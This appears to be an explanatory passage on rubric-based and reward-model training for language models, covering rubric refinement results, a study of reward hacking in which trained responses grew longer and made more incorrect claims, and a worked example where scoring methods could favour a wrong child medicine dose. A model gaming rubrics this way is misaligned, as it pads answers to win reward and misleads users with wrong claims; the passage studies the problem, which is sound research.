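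In a medical example, two answers tied until the model added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer mentioned. Across 1,000 prompts, refining the rubrics with four pairs of very good answers raised their accuracy on pairs of strong answers from 40.3% to 49.2%. Ties counted as errors, so accuracy below 50% doesn't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing.

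Refining the rubrics on varied pairs of very good answers also improved training. On health questions, a model trained with the original rubrics beat a stronger version of itself 21.7% of the time, while one trained with the refined rubrics won 34.4% of the time. The refined rubrics also raised the score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, from 0.300 to 0.351. Overoptimization still occurred, but it began later. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged which answers won, so the HealthBench result is better evidence of real improvement.

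The procedure requires a distinguishing feature every round, so when two answers are about equally good, it may turn an unimportant difference between them into a permanent criterion.

Rubrics can also encourage answers that include more. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, while only 8.6% rewarded it for leaving something out. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for those that rewarded containing something, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for those that rewarded leaving something out. Responses also became longer and made more incorrect claims, though the study doesn't establish that the imbalance caused this.

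### When the small difference is a wrong dose

Suppose two answers about a child's medicine are identical except that A correctly says 2.5 ml and B says 7.5 ml. The reward model scores A at 1.00 and B at 0.98 because almost all the text is the same, even though A's true value is far higher.

An ensemble helps if some of its models detect the mistake, since their low scores reduce B's average and widen the spread of its scores. It can do harm when the correct dose is unusual. The scores may then vary more for the right answer, and penalizing that variation or using the lowest score could select the familiar but wrong answer.

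When choosing between these two answers, soft best-of-n at a temperature of 0.1 would give 45% of users the wrong dose, while ordinary best-of-n would give it to none. If both answers scored well above the reference response, PAR would cut the training signal favouring the right dose from 0.02 to 0.0009. A fixed ceiling below both scores would remove that signal.

With SignCert-PO, the result depends on the reward model's features. If changing one digit barely changes those features, so that each answer lies 0.05 from the average, the radius is 0.2 and the update keeps 95% of its strength when ε is 0.01. If each answer lies 2 from the average, as in the earlier example, the update would promote the wrong dose.

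A rubric can include the correct dose if its writer knows it. Even then, averaging over many criteria gives an error in the dose little weight. With 20 criteria of average weight 2, failing one with the maximum weight of 3 lowers the score by only 0.075, and an answer could make that up by mentioning a few extra details. A developer who can check the dose would do better to reject every answer that gets it wrong before comparing scores.
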